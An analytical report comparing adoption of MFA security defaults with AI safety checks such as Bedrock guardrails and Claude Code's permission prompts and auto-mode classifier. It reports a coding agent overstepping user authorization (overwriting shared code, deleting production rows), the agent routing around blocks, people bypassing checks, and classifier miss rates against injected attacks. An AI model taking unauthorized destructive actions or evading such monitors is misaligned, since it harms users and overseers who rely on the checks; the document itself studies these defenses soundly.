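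In 2022 Microsoft began extending the defaults to existing customers. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022) explains that administrators could accept at once, postpone for up to 14 days, or opt out. Employees then had another 14 days to register. More than 94% of these customers kept the defaults on.

Microsoft chose customers who were unlikely to object, so the 94% figure is less impressive than it looks. The company started with organizations that had never changed their security settings and weren't using old software that can't handle MFA. Customers who have never changed their settings are the most likely to keep a new default. We shouldn't expect as high a share of AI deployers to keep a filter that a provider turns on for everyone, including those whose products it disrupts.

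The defaults were also fairly unobtrusive. Administrators had to use MFA at every login, but Microsoft asked everyone else for it only when a login's location, device or other details suggested a need. As with Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites, most people would rarely have seen the prompt after the first day.

Microsoft reports that organizations with security defaults suffered 80% fewer account break-ins than those without. The two groups contain different kinds of organization, which could bias the figure in either direction. The defaults were meant to help organizations with no security staff, which Weinert describes as often the most vulnerable, so the figure may understate the benefit. But attackers may also put more effort into large companies, which are more likely to write their own rules instead of using the defaults, so the figure may overstate it.

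### Google's automatic enrollment and GitHub's requirement

Google went further with personal accounts. According to Fortune (2021), it planned to automatically enroll 150 million people by the end of 2021 and gave YouTube creators until November 1 to turn on MFA themselves or lose access to their channels. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people, required MFA for over 2 million creators, and seen 50% fewer compromised accounts "among those users". Google did not publish how many people turned MFA off again.

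A 50% drop is much smaller than the 99% that Meyer and colleagues found at Microsoft. This may be partly because Google already asked for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, even on accounts without MFA, which would leave less for MFA to prevent. 9to5Google (2022) also quotes Google as comparing enrolled accounts with "those not enrolled". Google had selected accounts that were already set up suitably, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022). Their owners had probably already taken more care over security, so some of the 50% drop may be due to that care rather than to MFA. By late 2024 about 70% of Google's users had MFA, according to CRN's *MFA Mandatory For Google Cloud, Android And Workspace Users In 2025* (2024).

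GitHub had a reason to care about harm to outsiders, because an attacker who takes over a programmer's account can slip malware into software that thousands of other people install. In May 2022 GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need MFA by the end of 2023. It began enforcing the rule in March 2023, group by group, starting with the people whose accounts an attacker could use to do the most damage.

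Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). MFA use among all active contributors rose by 54%, though GitHub doesn't give the starting share. It also doesn't explain what happened to the rest of those who received the requirement, who may have abandoned their accounts, moved to another site, or not logged in since.

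GitHub received a third fewer requests for help when it required MFA, although it had expected more. It had spent a year redesigning the enrollment process, and it asked people to check that their second step still worked 28 days after they set up MFA. GitHub credits this check with helping 25% of users repair a faulty setup before it locked them out. A provider that plans to require a safety filter could similarly find and fix the most common false blocks before the deadline. GitHub hasn't published figures on whether the requirement reduced account takeovers, which was its purpose.

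### Requirements for cloud administrators

An administrator of a company's cloud account can delete its systems or copy all its data. Since 2024, the three largest cloud providers have been moving from recommending multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrator logins to requiring it. The table draws on AWS (2025), AWS's *Secure by Design*, Microsoft's guide to its MFA requirement, and Google Cloud's documentation from autumn 2026.

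| Provider | Who needs MFA | Start | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | Root users, who have full control of an account | May 2024 for the main accounts of organizations, all account types by June 2025 | An organization can remove root passwords from its secondary accounts |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Anyone who signs in to manage cloud resources | October 2024 for the web portal, October 2025 for other tools | No opt-out, but customers could delay the second stage until July 2026 |
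| Google Cloud | Personal accounts | May 2025 | None listed |
| Google Cloud | Company accounts that log in to Google with a password | October 2026 for existing customers | The company can take 90 more days or opt out |
| Google Cloud | Company accounts that log in through single sign-on | "To be announced" | Not yet required |

Microsoft's rule is the strictest. It covers test systems and the emergency accounts companies keep for when normal logins fail, and it overrides any exceptions in a company's own policies. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* (2025) reports that the portal requirement reached 100% of customers in March 2025. Microsoft applies the rule only in its public cloud, not in the separate clouds it runs for the US government and some other customers.

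In November 2024, Google announced that it would require MFA for all Google Cloud accounts, in phases ending by the end of 2025 (Biometric Update, *Google implements mandatory MFA and passkey expansion for cloud security*, 2024). Almost a year after that date, Google still had no start date for companies that use single sign-on, though many of them get MFA from their sign-on provider. Other companies can opt out, so for them the requirement is only a default. Google is stricter with administrators of Workspace, its office software. According to Google's *About 2SV enforcement for admins*, they can't bypass the rule once it applies to them, and any who can't use MFA must give up administrator rights.

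AWS reported that more than 750,000 root users turned on MFA between April and October 2024, but it didn't give the total number of root users or estimate how many would have turned on MFA anyway. None of the three providers appears to have published break-in rates from before and after its requirement.

### When the law requires it

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, requires companies to use MFA, one of the few specific technologies its cybersecurity rules mandate, and to certify each year that they comply with the rules. Yet in December 2021 the department found that MFA weaknesses were the security gap attackers most often exploited at financial companies. MFA was usually "absent, not fully implemented, or configured improperly", according to the department, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *NYDFS Issues New Guidance on Multifactor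 Authentication and Cybersecurity Frameworks* (2021). Orrick's *NYDFS addresses multi-factor authentication weaknesses* (2021) reports that such failures contributed to incidents that affected more than 18.3 million consumers between January 2020 and July 2021.

Some of these companies had certified that they complied. National Securities, a brokerage, certified compliance for 2018 but didn't have MFA or an equivalent on all its email accounts until August 2020, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties*. It paid $3 million under an order that Alston & Bird describes as the department's first to fault a company for a false certificate. Two life insurers paid $1.8 million over similar failings, according to Nixon Peabody's *NYDFS agrees to $1.8 million data breach settlement with two life insurers* (2021).

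Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, opened such a gap when it moved to a new email system in 2021 and didn't set up MFA for people who opened their email in a web browser, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. New York's Department of Financial Services fined the company $2 million in August 2025 after an attacker got into a mailbox with more than 100,000 messages. Pillsbury reports that the department also found Healthplex had filed improper certificates four years in a row. An AI deployer could lose a filter the same way if it moved its product to a new model and forgot to reattach the filter.

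These cases came to light after break-ins, so we can't infer from them what share of certificates are wrong. The people who signed the certificates may also have believed they were accurate, since a company can have MFA on nearly every system and not know about the one it missed. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) lists such gaps in MFA coverage among the problems its testers regularly see in companies' login policies. For example, companies often apply an MFA rule to named groups of employees, and anyone outside those groups can be left with only a password.

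Since November 2025, a stricter New York rule has required companies to use MFA for anyone who accesses any of their information systems, with limited exceptions (Data Protection Report, *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance*, 2026). In a February 2026 webinar, officials stressed that companies must enforce MFA, not merely buy the tools for it, and must document any substitute they rely on (Insure Reinsure, 2026). The rule doesn't prescribe a type of MFA, so companies can still pick a weak one.

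Cyber insurers also push companies toward MFA by asking about it on application forms and sometimes refusing cover without it. Like the regulator, they have difficulty finding out whether the answers are true. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had declared MFA on its application. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used MFA only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A company that might lose its cover has a strong reason to check its answers, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

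### How people get around it

Given a choice of methods, most people pick an easy one. Among Twitter accounts with MFA in late 2020, 80% used text messages, 31% an app and 0.5% a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer (some accounts used more than one method). Text messages are the least secure of these because an attacker can trick a phone company into transferring the victim's number. But the difference is small compared with the benefit of having any MFA. When attackers had the right password, text messages failed to stop them 1.66% of the time in Meyer and colleagues' data, compared with 0.97% for notifications from Microsoft's app.

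Platforms can steer people toward stronger login methods without forbidding weaker ones. GitHub still allows text messages but designed its enrollment pages to favor the alternatives, and the share of text messages fell by almost 25% in a year. AWS customers registered phishing-resistant MFA at more than twice the previous rate after AWS began accepting passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or a phone's screen lock.

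Companies also have to help people who lose their phones, and this help can undo the protection. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) reviewed the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer MFA and tested how recovery worked in practice. Many sites let a user turn off MFA with access to the account's email address, which an attacker may well have.

Exemptions can last longer than planned. After the thefts, Snowflake turned MFA on by default for new accounts in October 2024 and planned to block all password-only logins by November 2025. In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) gave a "temporary" exemption, to end by March 2026, to people who connect through outside analysis programs such as Power BI. According to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, the final deadline later moved to August 2026 and then to October 2026. Under that schedule, some employees could still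 reach company data through such a program with only a password in the summer of 2026, two years after the thefts. Trial accounts remain exempt.

Snowflake had practical reasons for the delay. Many of its logins come from automated programs, which can't enter a code from a phone, so customers have to rebuild those connections before Snowflake can block passwords. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a tool that finds the affected logins and lets customers request more time. Customers with the most complicated systems are the most likely to need an extension, and they may also hold the most data.

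People can also approve a login without thinking. With some kinds of MFA, the user only has to tap "approve" on a phone, so an attacker with a stolen password can keep sending requests until the user accepts one. An attacker got into Uber this way in September 2022, when a contractor refused several requests and then accepted one. A commentator quoted by SC Media calls this "MFA fatigue" and describes it as a growing problem. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day may tire similarly.

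Careless approval of login prompts doesn't seem to have been a common cause of break-ins in Meyer and colleagues' sample, where tapping to approve failed about as often as typing in a code from the same app (0.97% and 0.99%). But that sample contained only about 113 failures of any kind, too few to detect a modest difference. In 2023 Microsoft changed its app so that users must type in a number shown on the login screen to approve a login. This makes careless approvals harder but adds a few seconds to every legitimate login.

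## What usage data show about AI safety checks

AI companies have published far less about their customers' use of safety checks than Microsoft and GitHub have about MFA. The best figures cover two quite different checks. Orca Security, which scans companies' cloud accounts for weaknesses, counted the Bedrock customers that had set up a guardrail, a metered check that is off by default. Anthropic released data on permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Those prompts are free and were on by default until August 2026.

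### Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data that Orca collected in the second quarter of 2026 from more than 1,200 organizations on its platform. Of those that used Bedrock, 57.1% had not configured a guardrail.

About 43% of the Bedrock customers in Orca's data had set up a guardrail. That is a lot for an opt-in check that costs money, although Orca presents the result as a failure. Microsoft's free, opt-in MFA had reached fewer than 2% of its business users after a year. Part of the gap comes from what each company counted. Microsoft counted individual users, while Orca seems to count an organization with one guardrail on one product the same as an organization that filters everything. Orca's customers also already pay for security software, so they may be more careful than the average Bedrock customer.

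The sample may also be small. Orca doesn't say how many of the organizations used Bedrock, but it found 786 Bedrock agents and an average of about 15 per organization that used the service, which implies only about 50 organizations. With a sample that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 71% because of sampling error alone.

Elsewhere, the report gives the same 57% as the share of Bedrock customers that "run agents without guardrails", which is a different claim. A company that uses Bedrock only to summarize documents may have no agents, so we can't tell from the figure how many agents run unprotected.

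Orca sells security software, so it benefits if readers find its figures alarming. It also counted only AWS's own product, and deployers without that product may have bought a filter from another company or written one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more reassuring. It estimates that 80% of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent) made by customers' agents through Anthropic's API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The two figures could both be right, because Anthropic included many more kinds of safeguard and counted calls rather than agents, which gave more weight to agents that made more calls. Anthropic also relied on its own model, Claude, to judge whether a safeguard was present.

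A contradiction in another part of Orca's report is a reason to be careful with its headline numbers. Orca claims that 80% of the organizations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training models, keep all five of its insecure default settings. Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, Orca's own summary, repeats the claim and names the five settings. But the report also gives the share of organizations that keep each one:

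| Insecure default on SageMaker | Organizations that keep it |
|---|---|
| No encryption with the customer's own managed keys | 78.3% |
| Users have full control of the machine | 75.8% |
| Direct internet access | 74.6% |
| No private network | 70.8% |
| Older, less secure way for the machine to fetch its credentials | 47.9% |

An organization that keeps all five must keep the last one, so at most 47.9% can keep all five. The 80% would make sense as the share that keeps at least one.

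In Orca's 2024 report, 98% of SageMaker customers gave users full control of the machine and 77% used the older way of fetching credentials, so both defaults had become less common by 2026. Orca credits its customers' efforts for the drop, but Amazon could also have caused it by changing the defaults for new customers. Orca's comparison of the two years doesn't cover guardrails, so we can't use it to check whether more deployers set them up after AWS cut the price in December 2024.

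Orca didn't measure how many organizations had loosened Azure's filters or turned on Gemini's. On Azure and Google, it measured access controls and encryption, and found, for example, that 94% of organizations using Azure OpenAI still allowed logins with a simple key. Comparing filter use on the two platforms would be more informative than the Bedrock figure, because Azure's filters are on by default and Gemini's are off.

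### How programmers treat permission prompts

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before most of these actions unless the programmer had changed the settings. The prompts are free, so programmers' responses to them show how people treat a check whose only drawback is the interruption.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% rejection rate for the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts a task. Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But someone might reject a plan just because they would rather do the work another way, so the two rates don't measure the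 same thing.

What users do with their settings is better evidence that the prompts annoy them. Anthropic gave these figures for mid-2026:

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Turned off all prompts at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started a session with all prompts removed | 25% of interactive sessions |

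Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which can do nearly as much. It's unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with a rule. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A quarter of Claude Code sessions started without its approval check, which was free and on by default. Microsoft's business customers were less likely to turn off its multifactor authentication defaults, but those rarely interrupted most employees, whereas Claude Code could ask a programmer for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day.

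Some of these programmers may have had good reasons. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends removing all checks only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can do little damage. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 25% ran in one.

Experienced users turn off the approval prompts more often. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic had not yet released the classifier that can now replace manual approval, so most of these sessions probably ran with neither.

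People may choose fewer prompts because they get tired of them or learn to trust the agent, but the heaviest users may also have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day or more.

Anthropic cites more frequent interruptions as evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. This evidence is partly convincing, because someone who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong problem, but would be too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. The most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed correction or missing information (32%) and that it was slow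 or doing too much (17%). Danger isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

Human supervision also seems to be least common on the hardest tasks. On Anthropic's API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

### What happened when a prompt was dangerous

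Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to see whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did nothing.

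Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
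| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added very little to the classifier. If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognize, since they rejected about 5% of those and 15% of the ones it caught. This is discouraging for companies that plan to have staff catch what a filter misses.

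The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed the same.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. A programmer who could delete an employer's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more attentive than a programmer doing ordinary work.

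The commands may also have been easier for the classifier than an agent's real mistakes, which often look like reasonable steps toward what the user asked for. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the project. Because the test had only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

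The tester study also has no figure for false blocks, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In the earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, or about one in 250. Claude usually responds to a block by finding another way to do the job without involving the user, so *v* in the deployer's rule is much smaller here than when a patient's question about vaccines goes unanswered.

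Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a reason to want this result. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that I doubt these weaknesses could reverse it for routine prompts. They do make it unclear whether the classifier does better than a careful engineer who reads one command before changing an important system.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The difference supports the tester study, but not as strongly as it appears to, because users had to choose auto mode at that time, and those who did may have differed from other users in their habits or their work. Since the comparison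 included only flagged sessions, neither percentage measures how common serious harm is overall.

### Checks that are on but stop little

A company that keeps manual prompts can show an auditor that a person approved every command its agents ran. But if its staff behave like the testers, they would still approve about 86% of the dangerous commands. In the deployer's rule, *r* would be about 0.14, and closer to 0.05 by the end of a long session.

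Removing the prompts may therefore matter less than it appears to. For every 100 dangerous commands, about 86 would get past the prompts and all 100 would run without them, an increase of roughly 16%. Switching from prompts to the classifier would make a much bigger difference, since only 11 would get through. A survey that counts only whether a company has a check would record no change from that switch.

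Auto mode ignores a user's broadest permission rules, but by default, commands that match a narrower rule, such as permission to run a particular test command, still skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that a destructive option could run unchecked this way. An alternative setting sends every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

Attackers can also look for whatever a classifier misses. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%, and the classifier improved even on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The inserted attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do by itself, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be different. But the 7% miss rate is hard to reconcile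 with an Anthropic employee's statement to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

How much a check adds also depends on the model underneath. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That sounds like a triumph for the classifier, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they had no permission checks at all, so there was almost nothing left for it to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol benefited much more from a similar check in OpenAI's coding tool, which cut the success rate from 19% to 6%. (OpenAI has since updated that check.)

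This is some of the first evidence for the kind of argument Google makes for leaving Gemini's filters off by default. But it covers only one kind of attack on Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show whether Google is right about harmful text from Gemini.

### Free from August 7, default from August 14

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an opt-in preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might slightly increase cost and delay, because the classifier is a model that uses tokens. For subscribers, the classifier's work counted toward their plan's usage limits and was not billed separately, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026).

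On August 7, Anthropic made auto mode's safety check free by no longer counting it toward usage. A week later, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Because the changes came so close together, any rise in the check's use could be due to either one. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published usage figures from before and after the changes.

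The week in between, when auto mode was free but still opt-in, may not isolate the effect of the price, because Anthropic had announced both changes together and anyone who wanted auto mode could wait for it to become the default. Enterprise customers kept the old price and default for longer, so they are a possible comparison group. However, comparing against them would show only the combined effect of the two changes, and their administrators can choose the mode for everyone.

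I suspect the default mattered more than the price. Subscribers never saw the charge itemized on a bill, and making MFA free did little to increase its use until Microsoft also changed the default. But the price could have mattered more, because heavy users, who were most likely to want fewer interruptions, were also most likely to reach their usage limits.

The new default probably had the least effect on the users who most needed it, because Anthropic left existing choices in place. Some users saw a one-time offer to switch, but a programmer who had set Claude Code to start with no checks would have kept that setting unless they accepted the offer.

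Auto mode is also an unusual safety check because many people find it more convenient than the stream of prompts it replaces. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off all checks. A deployer that adds a guardrail to a chatbot gets no such benefit, so guardrails probably wouldn't spread as easily even if they became free and on by default.

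### What happened to enterprise and cloud customers

Anthropic planned to make both changes for Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month of the August announcement. The change to the default took somewhat longer, at least on Bedrock.

| Date in 2026 | Auto mode for customers on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|
| May 30 | Available with some models to customers who change a setting |
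| July 11 | Available without that setting, but not the default |
| September 10 | Still not the default in a test on Bedrock |
| Between September 18 and October 22 | Default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |

emi (2026), who ran the September test, gives the first three dates in *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*. Claude Code started with manual prompts, and auto mode was available with Claude Opus 4.8 but not with the older Sonnet 4.6. A company that stays on an older model, perhaps to save money, may therefore be unable to use the check.

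Anthropic widened the default in version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates a slightly earlier version to September 18, and Anthropic's documentation mentioned version 2.1.283 by October 22. If Anthropic also dropped the charge for these customers in that release, as it had planned, the effects of price and default will be even harder to separate than they are for subscribers. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default.

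Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained in November that hardly anyone had noticed the wider default and that it may have loosened companies' oversight of their agents. Ganglani gives no data on how many people noticed, but it is plausible that few did, because nothing reminds users of a prompt that has stopped appearing.

Whether oversight became looser depends on how a team reviewed commands before. Teams that approved almost everything are probably safer with the classifier, but those that read each command carefully may be worse off. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but under the new default they have to remember to do so.

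## When a metered, optional filter gets turned off, and what prevents it

A deployer is most likely to go without a filter when the provider bills for it separately and the charge grows with traffic. The risk rises if the filter costs a lot compared with the model, if customers notice it blocking harmless content, and if most of the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the deployer. It rises further if one person can remove the filter without anyone else finding out.

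AI usage data directly support only the condition about false blocks. Programmers removed Claude Code's permission prompts in a quarter of sessions, which suggests that people will turn off a check that keeps interrupting them, even if it's free. The effects of price and external harm are inferred from other products, such as deworming pills and signed domain names. The danger of leaving the decision to one person is inferred from cases like Healthplex, where a gap in multi-factor authentication opened during a change of email system.

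### Filters that never ran

Azure filters harmful content by default and deployers must apply to have the filter removed, while Bedrock applies a guardrail only if somebody sets one up. Most unfiltered products on Bedrock have therefore probably never had a guardrail, and a lower price won't influence deployers who have never looked at the setting.

Orca's finding that 57.1% of Bedrock customers had no guardrail doesn't separate those who never created one from those who deleted it. The figure may also include customers who keep a guardrail in their account but no longer attach it to their requests. AWS could distinguish these groups from its own records, which would probably show at least ten customers who never used a guardrail for each one who stopped. This prediction is based on analogy with two other cases. Hardly any Swiss firms chose green power before it became the default, and websites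 that had encryption rarely dropped it. If a third of the unfiltered customers had used a guardrail and given it up, the prediction would be wrong, and price and false blocks would be more to blame than the default.

### What prompts someone to remove a filter

The most obvious time for a company to turn off a filter is during a bill review, and the risk is greater if it has already cut other costs. Suppose a company handles a million exchanges of the size used earlier on Claude Sonnet 5. The model costs $5,250 and Bedrock's content filter costs $450, so a manager looking for savings would start with the model. If the company moves to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model costs about $440 and the filter, still $450, is the largest item left at the next review.

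A team that has promised to answer within one second may also decide that it can't spare 0.2 seconds for a filter. Or an engineer may turn the filter off after an important customer complains, intending to leave it off only for an afternoon. The complaints then stop, so nothing reminds the engineer to turn it back on.

Switching models can unintentionally weaken a filter. On Azure, deployers attach a filter configuration to each model deployment, so a new deployment would presumably use Microsoft's default until someone attached the company's own configuration. A tutoring company that had chosen the strictest setting could drop to the default "medium" this way without noticing.

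The idea that deployers tend to remove filters after an invoice, a complaint or a model change rests on analogy and a few complaints in help forums, because nobody has published a count of removals by cause. Providers could use their logs to check whether removals are more common in the weeks after these events than at other times. If they aren't, this account is wrong.

### Three deployers

The table lists predictions of what three deployers would have after a year under each of the five arrangements. "AI data" means that usage figures or documented cases from AI products support the prediction, though often weakly.

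| Arrangement | High-volume free chatbot | Bank's assistant | Small firm running coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked on | On, but the company may change providers (analogy) | On (analogy) | On, though some people run blocked commands themselves (analogy) |
| On, approval needed to remove | On at the loosest setting (AI data) | On at the default or stricter (analogy) | On, because few would apply (analogy) |
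| On, freely removable | Loosened or removed (AI data) | On (analogy) | Prompts often removed, classifier kept (AI data) |
| Off but free | Off (analogy) | On (analogy) | Off (analogy) |
| Off and metered | Off, or on for part of the traffic (analogy) | On (analogy) | Off (AI data) |

The chatbot earns a little from advertising and runs on a cheap model. For 100 million exchanges a month, the company would pay $44,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna and another $45,000 for Bedrock's content filter. If the filter blocked one harmless request in 1,000, it would also annoy users about 100,000 times a month. Users or strangers would bear most of the harm from an unfiltered answer.

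This company could spend less and still keep a filter. It could use AWS's newer interface to check only users' questions, for $14,000 a month. AWS also offers GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, a small model for classifying content, for $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 100-token verdict per check, that model could screen whole exchanges for about $14,000 a month too, but the company would have to build and maintain the software around it.

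The chatbot predictions would be wrong if most chatbot companies turned on a free filter within a year, or attached a metered one to every request. They would also be wrong if the busiest deployers kept a removable filter as often as the quietest ones, or left Azure's filters at "medium", or if chatbot companies facing locked checks changed providers no more often than other deployers do.

The bank has more to lose from a bad answer, and its security staff and regulators ask about its controls. The fee is also small for a bank. In AWS's own example, a support chatbot handles 1,000 questions an hour, and content filters and topic blocks together cost $0.90 an hour, or about $7,900 for a full year. The bank would therefore probably keep a filter under all five arrangements, and would be wrong to remove it over a fee that size.

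New York's experience with MFA suggests that the bank's main weakness will be a product that somebody forgot to cover. An audit would refute the predictions for the bank if it found that banks filter their assistants no more often than other deployers on the same platform. If it found that most of the gaps came from decisions to save money, forgotten products would not be the main weakness.

At the small firm, a bad command mostly damages the firm's own code and data, so external harm matters less. Speed matters more, and nobody is responsible for checking the settings. The firm would probably remove manual prompts and keep the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which interrupts people less. Anthropic reports that the classifier still blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, and that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

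By mid-2027, Anthropic's records could show whether a less annoying default helps keep checks on. It hasn't helped if people who first installed Claude Code after August 14, 2026 still start about a quarter of their sessions with all checks removed. The predictions for opt-in checks would be wrong if small firms set up guardrails as often as large ones, or if most of them turned on a free check without a prompt from the provider. The prediction for checks that need approval would be wrong if small firms applied at a high rate.

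In auto mode, a coding agent's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A programmer can still get around such a block by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, and the "locked" prediction for coding agents assumes that some will. The prediction would be wrong if session logs showed that programmers almost never do either.

### How a two-stage check works

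Because a thorough classifier costs too much to run on everything and a quick one makes too many mistakes, providers run the quick one on everything and the thorough one only on what it flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on recognizing objects in images, where a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the negative examples.

In Claude Code, many actions need no check at all, including reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, a model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model receives the same text again and reasons about it before deciding. The system can reuse most of the computation from the first pass because only the final instruction changes. Anthropic measured what the second stage adds:

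| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage corrects most of the mistaken blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful those actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 false blocks and misses roughly one more dangerous action. It is worth having unless a dangerous action does at least about 800 times as much harm as a false block, which could easily be true on a system that holds a company's only copy of its data.

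That calculation assumes that people would keep either version turned on. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block one harmless action in 12, and many programmers would probably turn it off. They would then be less protected than if they had kept a check that misses 17% of dangerous actions.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

Anthropic also runs Constitutional Classifiers on its models' conversations, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based that estimate on the length of 1,000 real exchanges.

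The current version of Constitutional Classifiers would add about 1% to computing costs if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three changes behind this result. The first was to judge each answer together with its question, which caught more disguised requests but increased the classifiers' compute by half. The second was to put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. Together with a newer model and better software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The third was to replace the front classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks the numbers the model computes while writing its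 answer for signs of harmful content. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no compute, and it reduced the total by another factor of eight. Starting from 23.7%, these changes imply an overhead of roughly 36%, then 7%, then 1%.

The saving didn't weaken protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break the final system, the lowest rate of any version Anthropic had tested.

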